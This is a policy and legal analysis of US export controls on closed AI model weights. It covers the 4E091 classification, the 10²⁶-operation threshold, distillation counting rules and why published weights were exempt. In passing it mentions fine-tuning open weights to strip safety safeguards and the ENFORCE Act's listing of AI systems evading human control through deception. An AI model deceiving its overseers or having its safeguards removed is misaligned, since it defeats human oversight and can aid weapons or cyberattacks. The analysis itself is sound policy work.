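# Export controls on closed AI model weights and the prospects for a multilateral control

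## How export controls classify technology, and what model weights are

Export controls are laws that require a company or person to get government permission before sending certain goods, software or technical information to another country. Some cover weapons, and others cover "dual-use" items such as machine tools, lasers, some chemicals and advanced computer chips, which have both civilian and military uses. In the United States, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) runs the dual-use controls under the Export Administration Regulations (EAR).

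In January 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) added a new kind of item to its control list, the weights of the largest unpublished AI models. It did so through its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), better known as the AI Diffusion Rule, which also widened the controls on AI chips. In May 2025 BIS announced that it would rescind the rule and, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025), told its officials not to enforce it. The wording nevertheless remained in the regulations. In mid-August 2026 BIS's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations* still contained a paragraph on foreign-made model weights.

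### What the weights are

In the January 2025 rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security described an AI model as a program that runs a series of mathematical operations on the user's input. The developer first decides which operations to use and how they fit together (the architecture), and writes this as computer code. At that stage the model's output is close to noise, because it still lacks good values for its weights, the numbers that set how much the result of each operation counts. A simple layer that connects each of 1,000 input values to each of 1,000 output values has a million weights, one for each connection, and a large model has many layers.

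Training sets the values of the weights. The developer runs large quantities of data through the model while an algorithm scores the output and adjusts the weights to make the next one a little better. This continues until the developer has used the computation it budgeted. The final weights make an arrangement of arithmetic work as a chatbot or a coding assistant.

Training code is less valuable than the weights. Someone who obtained the code without the weights would have to repeat the training, which BIS estimated would take thousands of advanced chips several months or more for the most advanced models. Architectures and supporting code are also often public or possible to reconstruct. The weights hold the result of that training, but they are stored as an ordinary file. A model with a trillion weights, at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes, which fits on a portable drive. The contrast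 between how hard weights are to produce and how easy they are to copy is a large part of the case for controlling them. BIS argued that after even one diversion, it would be difficult to stop further copies from spreading across the world.

Most people use an advanced model through an app or an application programming interface (API), which lets their software send requests to the model. The model runs on computers under the developer's control, so the developer can monitor requests, refuse some of them and close accounts. The developer cannot do this when someone runs a copy of the weights on their own machines. Anyone with the weights can also train the model a little further, which is one way to remove the safeguards that stop it from helping with, say, a chemical weapon. BIS therefore based its control on the physical location of the weights and put no new restriction on apps and APIs.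 This rule did not stop users in countries that could not receive the weights from querying the model.

A model is open-weight if anyone can download its weights, and closed-weight otherwise. The legal distinction depends on whether the weights have been "published". The Bureau of Industry and Security considers technology or software published once it is available to the public "without restrictions upon its further dissemination", for instance on an open website. A model therefore remains closed-weight if its developer shares the weights with a cloud company or a research partner under contract. Published material falls outside the EAR, with a few exceptions such as some encryption software, and the 2025 control did not cover open weights.

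### From the list to the license

The EAR are based on a 2018 statute, the Export Control Reform Act. Fergusson and Kerr (2021), in *The U.S. Export Control System and the Export Control Reform Act*, also list the Arms Export Control Act and the International Emergency Economic Powers Act as American export statutes. The 2018 Act, in the U.S. Code's *Export Control Reform* chapter, defines a dual-use item as one with civilian applications and also military, terrorism, weapons-of-mass-destruction or law-enforcement ones. That definition could cover a good deal of ordinary technology, but Congress asked for some restraint in passages that the Bureau of Industry and Security cited in its rule. Under those passages, controls should focus on "core technologies" that could pose a serious threat to national security, and the government must keep evaluating how the controls affect American technological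 leadership.

Suppose a developer in California wants to copy the weights of its newest model to its own data center in Warsaw.

The developer first has to determine whether the Export Administration Regulations (EAR) apply. They do, because they cover nearly everything in the United States, nearly all US-origin items wherever they are, and some items that foreign companies make with American technology. The EAR exclude published information, but the developer has not published the weights.

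Next the developer looks for the item on the Commerce Control List. Items that the EAR cover but the list does not name go into a residual class, EAR99, and most of them need no license for most destinations. Each listed item has one or more "reasons for control", such as national security or anti-terrorism. The developer looks these up on the Commerce Country Chart, a table of countries against reasons. According to the Code of Federal Regulations (2024), the list and the chart together show whether an item needs a license for a given country. The chart hardly mattered for model weights, since their entry required a license for every destination.

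Even then the developer may not have to apply for a license. The EAR contain license exceptions, which let an exporter go ahead without one if it meets certain conditions. The AI Diffusion Rule created an exception called Artificial Intelligence Authorization. The Californian developer could probably have used it, because it was open to American companies' facilities in most countries if they took specified security measures. The eCFR, the government's online edition of federal regulations, still included this exception in August 2026. If no exception is available, the developer applies to BIS, which reviews applications under a policy it has announced in advance, which ranges from a presumption of approval to a presumption of denial. Other parts of the EAR restrict exports to particular companies and for particular uses, so even an EAR99 item sometimes needs a license.

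The U.S. Code's *Penalties* section for the 2018 Act sets criminal penalties for a willful violation of up to $1 million in fines and, for an individual, up to 20 years in prison. Civil penalties do not require willfulness and can reach $300,000 or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. The Commerce Department can also revoke the violator's licenses and bar it from exporting controlled items. It is not obvious how to value the transaction when a company moves weights between two of its own computers, because it has not sold anything.

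### Reading "4E091"

Every entry on the list has an Export Control Classification Number, or ECCN. The ECCN for model weights was 4E091. The Bureau of Industry and Security publishes a key that explains what each part of an ECCN means.

| Part of the number | In 4E091 | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| First digit | 4 | Category: computers (there are ten categories, from nuclear materials to aerospace) |
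| Letter | E | Group: technology (A is equipment, B is test and production equipment, C is materials, D is software) |
| Second digit | 0 | Type of control: national security |
| Third digit | 9 | The United States controls the item unilaterally |
| Last digit | 1 | Serial number |

The 9 in 4E091 marks it as a control that the United States created on its own. A nearby entry, 4E001, covers technology for developing certain computers, and the zeros in its number mark it as a multilateral control. The 0 in 4E091 is a little misleading, because the entry lists regional stability and anti-terrorism as its reasons for control, and the key to ECCN numbering assigns both to a different digit. ECCNs are used to organize entries, and the text of each entry determines what it covers.

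The letter E denotes technology, which the EAR treat as a separate type of item from commodities and software. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Definitions of terms as used in the Export Administration Regulations (EAR)* defines a commodity as any article, material or supply that is neither technology nor software. *Technology Definitions*, from the Defense Technology Security Administration, a Pentagon agency, reproduces the regulatory definition of technology as the information necessary to develop, produce, use or repair an item. That information can take forms such as blueprints, formulae and "models", by which the drafters presumably meant engineering models.

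Weights fit awkwardly in the technology category because people don't read them the way an engineer reads a blueprint. A model can have a trillion weights, and a program multiplies by them. BIS introduced AI models in the rule as "software programs" but put their weights under technology. It got around the definition of technology by making the numbers themselves the controlled item. The heading of 4E091 names the "parameters" of certain models, and a note defines a parameter as any value learned during training.

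### When a file counts as an export

The Bureau of Industry and Security defines an export as any shipment or transmission out of the United States, in any manner. Uploading weights from the United States to a server in Warsaw is therefore an export, and so is carrying them there on a laptop. Sending them on from Warsaw to Dubai is a "reexport", which the EAR also cover.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (2016) revised its definitions with cloud computing in mind, and the regulations now exempt some encrypted transfers. Sending or storing unclassified technology is not an export if end-to-end encryption of a sufficient standard protects it, no third party has the means to decrypt it, and the sender does not intentionally store it in Country Group D:5 (the countries under a US arms embargo, including China). Knowingly handing over the key requires the same permission as handing over the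 file. Since an operator ordinarily has to decrypt a model before running it, the exemption is probably more useful to a company that wants a backup copy abroad than to one that wants to serve customers from there.

An export can also happen without anything leaving the country. If a company in the United States releases controlled technology to a foreign national there, the EAR treat this as a "deemed export" to that person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. Letting the person inspect the technology or discussing it with them can count as a release. The University of Pittsburgh's *Deemed Exports* guidance warns that a foreign student's part in research on controlled technology may raise the issue even when the work never leaves campus. US permanent residents (green card holders) count as US persons for this purpose.

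The decision by the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) to classify weights under E (technology) rather than D (software) mattered for deemed exports. Releasing software is a deemed export only if it is source code, the form that programmers write and read, and not object code, the compiled form that a computer runs. Technology has no such exception. Had BIS classified weights as software, a laboratory could have argued that a file of machine-readable numbers is much closer to object code than to source code, and that its foreign engineers could therefore work with it without a license. That argument is unavailable under E, although one could still question what seeing a weights file "reveals" to an engineer. The deemed-export requirement was less of a problem in practice because BIS waived it for employees of companies headquartered in the United States or in 18 listed partner destinations.

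### The four supplier regimes

Countries that make sensitive technology have reason to coordinate their export controls, since a buyer refused by one can try another. They do so through four supplier regimes, groups of states that agree on common control lists. The Wassenaar Arrangement covers conventional arms and general dual-use technology, including computers and electronics. The Nuclear Suppliers Group covers nuclear materials and equipment, along with dual-use items that could help build nuclear weapons. The Missile Technology Control Regime covers missiles, rockets and drones that could deliver weapons of mass destruction, and the Australia Group covers chemicals, biological agents and the equipment for making them. None of these lists binds an exporter directly. Each government has to write the agreed entries into its own law, which can take a while. For example, decisions that the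 Wassenaar states made in 2017 reached American exporters in October 2018, when the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Wassenaar Arrangement 2017 Plenary Agreements Implementation* (2018) amended the Commerce Control List. The wording can carry over almost intact, as in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Sensitive List*, which takes its item descriptions straight from the Wassenaar list of the same name. When the United States lists an item on its own, as it did with model weights, no other member has to follow.

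## What the January 2025 rule counted as controlled weights

The heading of 4E091 covered the parameters of any AI model trained with 10²⁶ or more operations, and no further list of items followed. A computer performing a trillion operations a second would need about three million years to complete that many. The heading applied regardless of what the model could do or what its developer built it for, so it would have covered a weather model trained with that much computation as well as a chatbot.

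The notes below the heading considerably change what it covers. They explain how to count operations. They also exclude published weights, most models that companies build on those weights, and closed models trained with fewer operations than a threshold, which rises as published models improve.

### Counting the operations

In the notes the Bureau of Industry and Security worked through a small example that leads to the usual formula for estimating training compute. Take a layer with a million weights. For each piece of training data, the computer multiplies every weight by an input and adds the result to a running total. That makes two operations per weight, or two million for the layer. The computer then works backward from the error in the output, to find out how to adjust each weight and how much of the error came from earlier layers. This backward pass costs about twice as much as the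 forward pass, another four million operations. The total is six operations per weight for each piece of data. Over a whole training run:

> operations = 6 × parameters × training tokens

Tokens are the pieces into which developers split text, typically a short word or part of a longer one.

Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model from 2024 with 405 billion parameters, on about 15.6 trillion tokens. Six times 405 billion times 15.6 trillion is about 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations, a little over a third of the threshold. Epoch AI, a research group that keeps a database of AI models, reports the same figure. Meta would have needed about 41 trillion tokens to reach 10²⁶ with a model of that size.

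For sparse models, which use only a fraction of their parameters for each token, the formula should count only the active parameters, because the idle ones take no part in the computation. One such model is Kimi K2, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. According to the Kimi Team's *Kimi K2* (2025), it has 1 trillion parameters, of which 32 billion are active for any one token, and Moonshot trained it on 15.5 trillion tokens. Using the 32 billion active parameters gives about 3 × 10²⁴, or 3% of the threshold. Using the full trillion would give 9.3 × 10²⁵, wrongly placing K2 just below the threshold. K2 has more than twice as many parameters as Llama 3.1 405B but took about a thirteenth of the computation to train.

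BIS counted pre-training (the long first run on general data) and any later training, such as fine-tuning, but not data collection and curation. Failed runs and small experiments presumably don't count either, since they are not steps in training the model being exported, but the notes do not cover them. The simple formula misses some arithmetic, such as the operations that compare the tokens of a long text with one another, so a developer close to the threshold would want to rely on its own logs.

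### Which models exceed the threshold

In mid-2025 Epoch AI listed 33 models that it thought had taken at least 10²⁵ operations to train. It thought only two of them had taken more than 10²⁶, and both were closed.

| Model | Weights | Estimated training operations |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 3 (xAI) | Closed | 4.6 × 10²⁶ |
| Claude Opus 4 (Anthropic) | Closed | 1.5 × 10²⁶ |
| GPT-4.5 (OpenAI) | Closed | 6.4 × 10²⁵ |
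| Llama 3.1 405B (Meta) | Open | 3.8 × 10²⁵ |
| Kimi K2 (Moonshot AI) | Open | 3 × 10²⁴ |

The K2 figure comes from the formula above and the others from Epoch AI. Only the figures for Grok 3 and Llama are at all precise. Epoch AI marked its figure for Claude Opus 4 as speculative and gave a range of 5 × 10²⁵ to 2 × 10²⁶, which straddles the threshold. It inferred the GPT-4.5 figure from benchmark scores. When Epoch AI tried that method on models whose compute it knew, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average, which would be enough to put GPT-4.5 above the threshold. For several other models, including OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, it gave no figure. An outsider therefore often can't tell whether 4E091 would cover a model, although its developer can.

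The evidence that the closed models of 2026 exceed the threshold is mostly indirect. BIS observed in the rule that leading developers scale up their training several-fold each year. xAI passed the threshold more than fourfold in early 2025, so GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, which led Epoch AI's *Data Insights* capability rankings in September 2026, probably passed it too. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* projected ten notable models above 10²⁶ by 2026 and more than 200 by 2030.

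It is less clear whether any open-weight model has reached the threshold of 10²⁶ operations. BIS knew of none that had in January 2025. The largest since then is Kimi K3, whose weights Moonshot had released by 27 July 2026, according to Willison's *moonshotai/Kimi-K3* (2026). Moonshot AI's model card, *Kimi K3*, lists 2.8 trillion parameters, of which 104 billion are active. At that size, pre-training would pass 10²⁶ operations only after about 160 trillion tokens, ten times as many as K2 was trained on. Pre-training on 50 trillion tokens, a number chosen purely for illustration, would take about 3 × 10²⁵ operations. K3 therefore probably stayed below the threshold, unless Moonshot used an enormous amount of compute in later training.

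Grok 3 would be a clear case if xAI published it. Jiang's *Elon Musk's xAI joins open-source AI race against China* reports that Elon Musk promised in August 2025 to publish it within about six months. TechBriefly's *Elon Musk confirms xAI will open source Grok 3 model* (2026) reports that he repeated the promise in February 2026, when the six months were up.

### Further training of a published model

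Many companies download an open-weight model, train it further on their own data and keep the new weights unpublished. If the original model took more than 10²⁶ operations to train, so did the new one. Without some exemption, a hospital software company that fine-tuned a large enough open model would own controlled technology.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) therefore gave such models an allowance. They stay outside 4E091 unless the additional training exceeds 2.5 × 10²⁵ operations or 25 percent of "the training 'operations' defined in Note 2", whichever is higher. The entry has two notes numbered 2, a technical one that explains how to count operations and another that sets the moving floor for closed models. BIS more likely meant the floor, because 2.5 × 10²⁵ is exactly a quarter of 10²⁶. On that reading, the allowance stays at 2.5 × 10²⁵ operations until the floor passes 10²⁶,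 and after that it is a quarter of the floor.

In a second drafting slip, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) gave the fixed figure as 2 × 10²⁵ in its explanation of the rule, while the regulation itself has 2.5 × 10²⁵. BIS had published no correction by July 2026. The regulation's wording binds exporters, so the higher figure is safer to cite.

BIS described the allowance as covering a "relatively small amount" of extra training. It is small next to 10²⁶ operations, but it equals about two thirds of the computation used to train Llama 3.1 405B and more than eight times the estimate for K2. A company could therefore do a great deal of further training on a published model before 4E091 applied.

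### The moving floor

4E091 excludes closed models trained with fewer operations than a set threshold. The threshold is the number of operations someone would need, using the most efficient published methods, to train a model as capable as the most advanced published one. Capability is measured by the score on an aggregate of widely used benchmarks. The Bureau of Industry and Security reasoned that nobody would have reason to steal the weights of a closed model if they could download a better one.

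Suppose a developer publishes a model trained with 3 × 10²⁶ operations, and it is the best published model. If no published method would reach the same performance with fewer operations, the floor is 3 × 10²⁶. 4E091 then no longer covers a closed model trained with 2 × 10²⁶ operations, so that entry no longer restricts the export of its weights.

However, the floor depends on the computation someone would need, not on what the developer used. If the developer was wasteful and other researchers had already published a method that gets the same result with 1.5 × 10²⁶ operations, the floor is 1.5 × 10²⁶, and the closed model at 2 × 10²⁶ stays under control. BIS added that the number "should not decrease with algorithmic improvements", presumably so that a better method published a year later would not bring a model already freed from control back under it.

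A company would struggle to work out the floor by itself, because it would have to know what the best published methods could achieve at a scale where perhaps nobody had tried them. BIS let exporters rely on its guidance, or on any technical opinions that the US AI Safety Institute and the Department of Energy issued. Otherwise an exporter could ask BIS to classify the model.

BIS said the exclusion was for closed models "less powerful than the most powerful open-weight model". The entry, though, compares amounts of computation rather than capability. A closed developer with better private methods might train a more capable model with 2 × 10²⁶ operations than the open developer did with 3 × 10²⁶. BIS knew that this was possible, since it credited closed developers with proprietary advances that gave them more capability for the same computation. The exclusion would then leave uncontrolled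 a model stronger than any available for download.

In 2026 the opposite error looks more likely, with the rule controlling a model weaker than one anyone can download. Moonshot said that K3 trailed Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol overall but beat every other model it tested, including Claude Opus 4.8, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's 2.8-trillion-parameter Kimi K3 beats Claude Fable 5 in Frontend Code Arena*. Claude Opus 4, a much earlier model in the same series as Opus 4.8, is surely weaker than K3. If training a model as good as K3 takes only 5 × 10²⁵ operations, the floor is 5 × 10²⁵. Claude Opus 4 probably took about three times that, so 4E091 would still cover it. The floor has no effect until matching the best published model takes more than 10²⁶ operations.

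Critics have worried more about the floor rising. *The Open Weight Paradox*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, describes a ratchet in which the exemption covers more closed models as open ones improve. BIS would probably not have disputed this, because it expected controls on models behind the frontier to be ineffective. But the rising floor is awkward for a US control because the entry counts open models regardless of who published them, so a release by a company in Beijing could remove the US license requirement for American weights. This could happen quickly if the floor tracked capability as BIS intended. Epoch AI found in October 2026 that the best open-weight model, Z.ai's GLM-5.3, was six to seven months behind the best closed models in cyber capabilities.

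### Where the threshold came from

The figure of 10²⁶ comes from President Biden's Executive Order 14110 on AI, published in November 2023 (Federal Register, 2023). The order directed the Commerce Department to make companies report on their most powerful models. Companies had to describe their training plans, say who held the weights and how they were protected, and share the results of red-team tests, in which people try to get a model to do something dangerous. Until Commerce set its own criteria, the duty applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and to computing clusters with a theoretical capacity of 10²⁰ operations a second, enough to perform 10²⁶ operations in about twelve days at full speed. AGORA, a database of AI policy documents, lists the order as defunct in its entry *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use*.

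The order also had a threshold of 10²³ operations, a thousand times lower, for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) left this threshold out of 4E091. The omission is odd because BIS's own example of how AI might help someone build a chemical or biological weapon was a model trained on data about chemical compounds or biological sequences. A biology model trained with 10²⁴ operations fell under the 2023 reporting duty but needed no license under 4E091.

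A threshold suited to deciding who must file a report may not suit deciding who needs a license, because a mistake about licensing does a company much more harm. BIS defended keeping the threshold at 10²⁶ by saying that the weights of models below it were already on servers across the world and that foreign developers had comparable models, so controlling them would achieve little. This fits Epoch AI's estimates, which put nearly every model released up to mid-2025 below the threshold. BIS also expected the next generation of models, those at 10²⁶, to make activities that threaten national security significantly easier. It cited the agreement of technical experts across the government, which outsiders cannot check.

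### The ENFORCE Act

Congress considered a control on weights eight months before BIS adopted one. The *Enhancing National Frameworks for Overseas Restriction of Critical Exports Act* (2024), or ENFORCE Act, was a House bill that would have amended the Export Control Reform Act. It would have let the President require Americans to get a license before exporting a "covered artificial intelligence system", which included the weights, or before doing other work that might support the development of one.

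The bill had no compute threshold and covered any system that performed well at tasks that pose a serious risk to national security. Its examples were making it substantially easier to build chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities automatically, and evading human control through deception. A system counted even if it had safeguards against misuse. It also counted if someone could foreseeably modify it to have such abilities, or if one could reasonably expect it to have them because it resembled models in which they had appeared unexpectedly. The definition was interim, and the Commerce Department would have had a year to write a lasting one.

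The bill's sponsor, Representative Michael McCaul, argued that BIS could stop shipments of advanced chips but lacked "clear legal authority" over AI systems, according to WTTL's *AI Export Controls Act Clears House Committee*. In support of the bill, the Foundation for American Innovation's *The ENFORCE Act Secures America's AI Leadership in the Race Against China* stressed that it imposed no controls by itself and only confirmed that BIS's authority extended to weights. The House Select Committee on China said BIS would gain no authority over existing systems, but the bill as introduced contains no such exemption. The software industry association SIIA objected that licensing would hold back American companies and benefit foreign ones, and that AI changes too fast for such a regime. It preferred to build on Executive Order 14110 and on reviews by the AI Safety Institute.

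The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill by 43 votes to 3 on 22 May 2024, the last action listed in LegiScan's *US HB8315* (2024). BIS issued its January 2025 rule under the 2018 Act alone, so it evidently thought its authority was clear enough. It also chose a numerical test instead of the bill's list of dangerous abilities.

### Training compute as a measure of danger

The Bureau of Industry and Security called training compute a "reasonable proxy" for how well a model performs. It relied on research showing that performance depends largely on the number of parameters, the amount of data and the amount of computation. Researchers disagreed about whether extra parameters or extra data help more, but they broadly agreed that more computation is associated with better performance when the architecture is held fixed. Epoch AI takes a similar view, citing the link between training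 compute and benchmark scores.

A compute threshold is also more practical for exporters, who have to know whether they need a license before they send the file. They can work out their training compute in advance from their budget, but they can test for dangerous abilities only once they have something to test, and the result depends on how hard the testers try. Under the ENFORCE Act's definition, two honest companies could have disagreed about whether the law covered the same model. Such disagreements should be rare with a threshold of 10²⁶ operations.

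The evidence that BIS cited does not fully support the control, though. It concerns models with the same architecture, and architectures and training methods keep improving. *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report*, a commentary on Moonshot's own account, says that K3 gets about 2.5 times as much out of its computation as K2, which came out about a year earlier. If other developers progressed at the same pace, a model trained with 4 × 10²⁵ operations in 2026 would be as capable as one trained with 10²⁶ in 2025. The newer model would fall below the threshold, even though BIS wanted to control its 2025 equivalent. Meanwhile, growing budgets push more and more models above the threshold. Epoch AI concluded that regulators who use such a threshold must either cope with a large number of models or raise it over time. Raising it would reduce the paperwork but leave even more capable models uncontrolled.

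In distillation, a developer trains a "student" model on the output of a stronger "teacher", and the student picks up much of the teacher's ability with far less training. BIS wrote a counting rule to address this. If more than ten percent of the student's training operations use unpublished data from a single model, the developer has to add to the student's total the operations used to generate the data and, if the teacher's weights are unpublished, the operations used to train the teacher.

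Suppose a company trains a closed teacher model with 2 × 10²⁶ operations and a student model with 3 × 10²⁵, and a fifth of the student's training uses the teacher's output. Generating text takes only the forward pass, which uses two operations per active parameter for each token. If the teacher has 100 billion active parameters and generates a trillion tokens, that adds only 2 × 10²³ operations to the student's total. The teacher's training adds another 2 × 10²⁶, which brings the total to about 2.3 × 10²⁶, so 4E091 covers the student. If only 8% of the student's training had used the teacher's output, the total would have stayed at 3 × 10²⁵ and 4E091 would not have covered the student.

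The rule works reasonably well for a company that distills its own models and does not try to stay just under ten percent, but less well for one that buys access to a competitor's model and trains on its answers. That company would need to know how much computation went into the competitor's model, which even Epoch AI can often only guess.

In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks such as fixing a bug, a program scores the attempts, and training strengthens whatever led to a good score. Developers now rely on it heavily. *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report* says that Moonshot made K3 using nine teacher models, each trained with reinforcement learning, and ran 51.2 million sandboxes (isolated virtual machines in which the model can practice) across training and evaluation. 4E091 counts reinforcement learning as further training, but it is debatable whether it also counts the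 computation used for the attempts. BIS excluded data collection, but it included "all steps" of later training, and its distillation rule treats earlier versions of the same model as a source of data. On balance, the attempts probably count, at least when they supply more than ten percent of the training.

A bigger problem is that the rule counts every operation equally. Using 10²⁵ operations to train a model to break into computer systems could easily make it more dangerous than using the same number to train it to predict web pages. This matters most for the allowance for published models. A company could take the best open-weight model, train it with 2 × 10²⁵ operations of reinforcement learning on hacking tasks, and end up with unpublished weights that 4E091 does not cover.

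4E091 also does not count the computation a model uses after training. Reasoning models write out long chains of intermediate steps before they answer, and they tend to do better when they can write more. This loosens the link between training compute and performance, which is why Epoch AI declined to estimate the training compute of models such as o1 from their benchmark scores. The danger of a stolen file also depends partly on the thief's hardware. Someone with a few chips could run the model, but could not let it reason at length or run thousands of copies at once. Export controls on chips help here, but better hardware and software are making this kind of use cheaper. Epoch AI calculated in November 2026 that the world's capacity to run AI agents had grown 4.6-fold in a year, while computing capacity itself had grown 2.6-fold.

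BIS promised to consider better measures of capability as they became available. The US government has since tried one in a different setting. Under Executive Order 14409 of 2026, officials use classified benchmarking to identify the frontier models that the order covers, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Such tests can directly measure the abilities that worry the government, and developers could not evade them through distillation or clever training. But a developer cannot run a classified test on its own model, so it has to wait for the government to tell it whether the model is covered.

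## Why published weights were exempt

Two provisions kept open weights out of the January 2025 control. The Export Administration Regulations (EAR) exclude published technology and software in general, and a note in 4E091 specifically excluded published weights.

The general exclusion is much older than the rule on weights. It appears in section 734.3 of the EAR alongside several related exclusions. Stony Brook University's *Regulatory Definitions of Publicly Available, Public Domain, and Published Overview* lists exclusions for information that results from fundamental research, that universities release in catalog courses, or that appears in patents. Section 734.7 defines "published", and the eCFR's *§ 734.7 Published* gives a non-exhaustive list of ways to publish: subscriptions open to anyone, public libraries, open conferences, public websites, and the submission of a manuscript or dataset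 for publication.

An article in the National Law Review explained that published weights were already outside the EAR, so no entry on the control list could have covered them. The note in 4E091 was therefore mostly a reassurance. The note would matter if the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) narrowed the general exclusion, as it already has for some encryption software and for files that let a machine make a gun. BIS would probably have to change both the exclusion and the note to control published weights.

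BIS repeated the exemption in the data center security guidelines that came with its *AI Diffusion Rule* (2025), stating that nothing in them applies to or prevents "intentional publication of model weights, data, or code".

### What counts as published

A developer publishes its weights when it posts them on a public website for anyone to download, copy and pass on. The definition explicitly covers such postings, wherever the downloader lives. The University of Pittsburgh's *Education and Research* page states that even a person from an embargoed country may download publicly available information from the university's site.

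The weights are still unpublished when the developer starts the upload, though, and the server may be abroad. *Supplement No. 1 to Part 734* of the Code of Federal Regulations, an older set of official questions and answers, addressed this problem for a scientist who wanted to send a paper to a foreign journal. The scientist needed no license, because the EAR do not cover technology "made public by the transaction in question". The same reasoning should cover an upload to a public site. It is less clear that it covers a copy sent to a foreign hosting company a week early so that the company can offer the model on release day. That copy is private for a week, and the developer could still decide not to publish the weights.

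Some developers ask people to fill in a form before they download. If everyone who fills it in gets the file, the arrangement resembles a subscription open to any individual who wants one, which the definition includes even when the publisher charges for it. If staff read the forms and turn some applicants away, the weights are not publicly available in any ordinary sense. The definition leaves unclear whether weights count as published when a website automatically blocks visitors from a few countries, as American companies often do because of sanctions. The University of Washington's *Publicly Available (EAR)* guidance refers to websites "with no access controls", which would rule out even a form that gives everyone the file. That is one university's reading, but a cautious exporter might follow it.

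License terms are harder to assess. *BIS Issues Long-Awaited Export Controls on AI* (2025), by the law firm WilmerHale, says that many open models would escape the control "depending on the terms of their license". The definition of "published" concerns restrictions on further dissemination, so a ban on certain uses should not matter by itself. Meta's license for Llama 3.1, for example, prohibits military use and requires companies with more than 700 million monthly users to get separate permission. According to Lawfare, removing a Llama model's safeguards also plausibly violates its license. But people who accept Meta's terms may copy the weights and pass them on, so Llama 3.1 probably counts as published.

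A license that forbids recipients to pass the weights to certain people does restrict dissemination. Tencent, a Chinese technology company, has released models under licenses that do not allow distribution in the European Union. Read literally, the definition excludes such weights even though anyone can download them. A developer that, as a precaution, forbids users to pass its weights to a foreign military may therefore lose the exemption, which it could keep by leaving that clause out.

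Giving weights to a chosen group of researchers is not publication, however large the group, with one possible exception. The definition includes material, such as manuscripts, datasets and algorithms, that someone submits to "researchers conducting fundamental research" with the intention of making it public if it is accepted for publication or presentation. A developer that lets outside researchers test a model for a month before releasing it to everyone might qualify, although the wording fits a journal article better than a company's release plan. A developer that lends out weights for a study but means to keep them closed would not qualify, because only the study would become public. The exception matters because staged releases are fairly common. Hugging Face, which hosts open models, gave GPT-2, LLaMA and Stable Diffusion as examples in its *2024 NTIA Response* (2024).

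In February 2023, Meta gave the first LLaMA only to approved researchers, but within about two weeks someone had posted the weights online. The EAR do not specify who must make material available for it to count as published, or whether that person needs the right to do so. On a literal reading, leaked weights are published once they are on an open website, though the developer's copyright and trade secrets arguably still restrict their further dissemination. BIS's own wording supports both readings. The data-center guidelines protect only "intentional" publication, while BIS's press release, *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Regulatory Framework for the Responsible Diffusion* (2025), exempted models with "widely available" weights, which would include leaked ones.

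A license requirement would do little to keep a leaked file from foreign governments that can download it. Classifying leaked weights as published could matter more to American companies, because a leak of one company's best model could then raise the moving floor and free its competitors' weaker models from control. If a thief instead sells the weights privately to a single buyer, they are not published and stay controlled.

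### NTIA's case for monitoring

BIS decided on the exemption six months after another Commerce Department agency, the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), reported on open weights. Executive Order 14110 had called for the report. NTIA, which advises the president on telecommunications and information policy, asked for public comments in February 2024 and published *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* that July.

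Akin Gump's *NTIA Releases Report on Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024) describes the method of NTIA's report as a "marginal risk analysis", which considers the danger that comes specifically from open weights rather than from AI in general. Suppose an open model can explain how to make a toxic chemical. If a closed model or a textbook gives the same explanation, publishing the weights adds little risk. If the closed model refuses to answer and users can remove the open model's safeguards, publishing the weights adds more. The same comparison applies to benefits, so NTIA could count only those that come specifically from open weights.

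Among the benefits of open weights, NTIA (2024) stressed that small companies, researchers, nonprofits and individuals can build on models they could not have trained themselves. It noted that Meta expected to have 350,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips by the end of 2024, while leading universities had hundreds. If a few companies kept the best models to themselves, they could entrench their position and slow innovation. But NTIA called the effect of open weights on this problem uncertain, since a small company that downloads a model still depends on a large one to train the next.

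The evidence on risk was thin as well. NTIA relied on the public comments and existing research, and it admitted that these gave "relatively little insight" into future models, according to Nextgov's *NTIA advocates open AI model weights in report to White House* (2024). It also thought the marginal risks and benefits would be extremely hard to quantify even with perfect predictions of a model's abilities. It therefore advised the government not to restrict open weights for the time being, and to gather the evidence needed to decide later.

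NTIA wanted the government to first collect evidence on the capabilities, risks and benefits of open models, and on how far they differ from proprietary ones. The government would then compare this evidence with thresholds set in advance, to judge whether the risks had become large enough to change policy. If they had, it would act, and NTIA kept restrictions on release as an option.

This was a reasonable response to weak evidence in 2024, but it depends on the government choosing the thresholds and keeping up with the models. Publication cannot be undone, so a warning that comes after a release is too late for that model. The marginal approach can also miss risk that builds up over successive releases. Each new model may be only slightly more dangerous than the last one anyone could download, even if the total change over three years is large. A government could avoid this by comparing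 new models with a fixed starting point as well as with the latest alternatives.

### The balance BIS struck

Like NTIA, BIS concluded that the economic and social benefits of letting developers publish weights without a license outweighed the risks at that time. The law firm Milbank's *BIS Issues New Rule Expanding Controls on Export, Reexport and Transfer* (2025) described the exemption as reflecting the government's "present assessment", which left BIS room to change its mind.

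Published weights carried the same risks that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) used to justify controlling closed weights. Drawing on intelligence and homeland security assessments, BIS feared that advanced models would help non-experts build weapons of mass destruction, support powerful cyberattacks and assist mass surveillance. It also expected models "in the hands of validated entities operating under secure conditions" to improve access to healthcare, education and food, and to help with problems such as climate change. That expectation supports licensing closed weights better than it supports open release, since anyone can download a published model and run it under any conditions. The case for openness has to rest on the kind of benefits that NTIA described, such as cheaper research and more competition.

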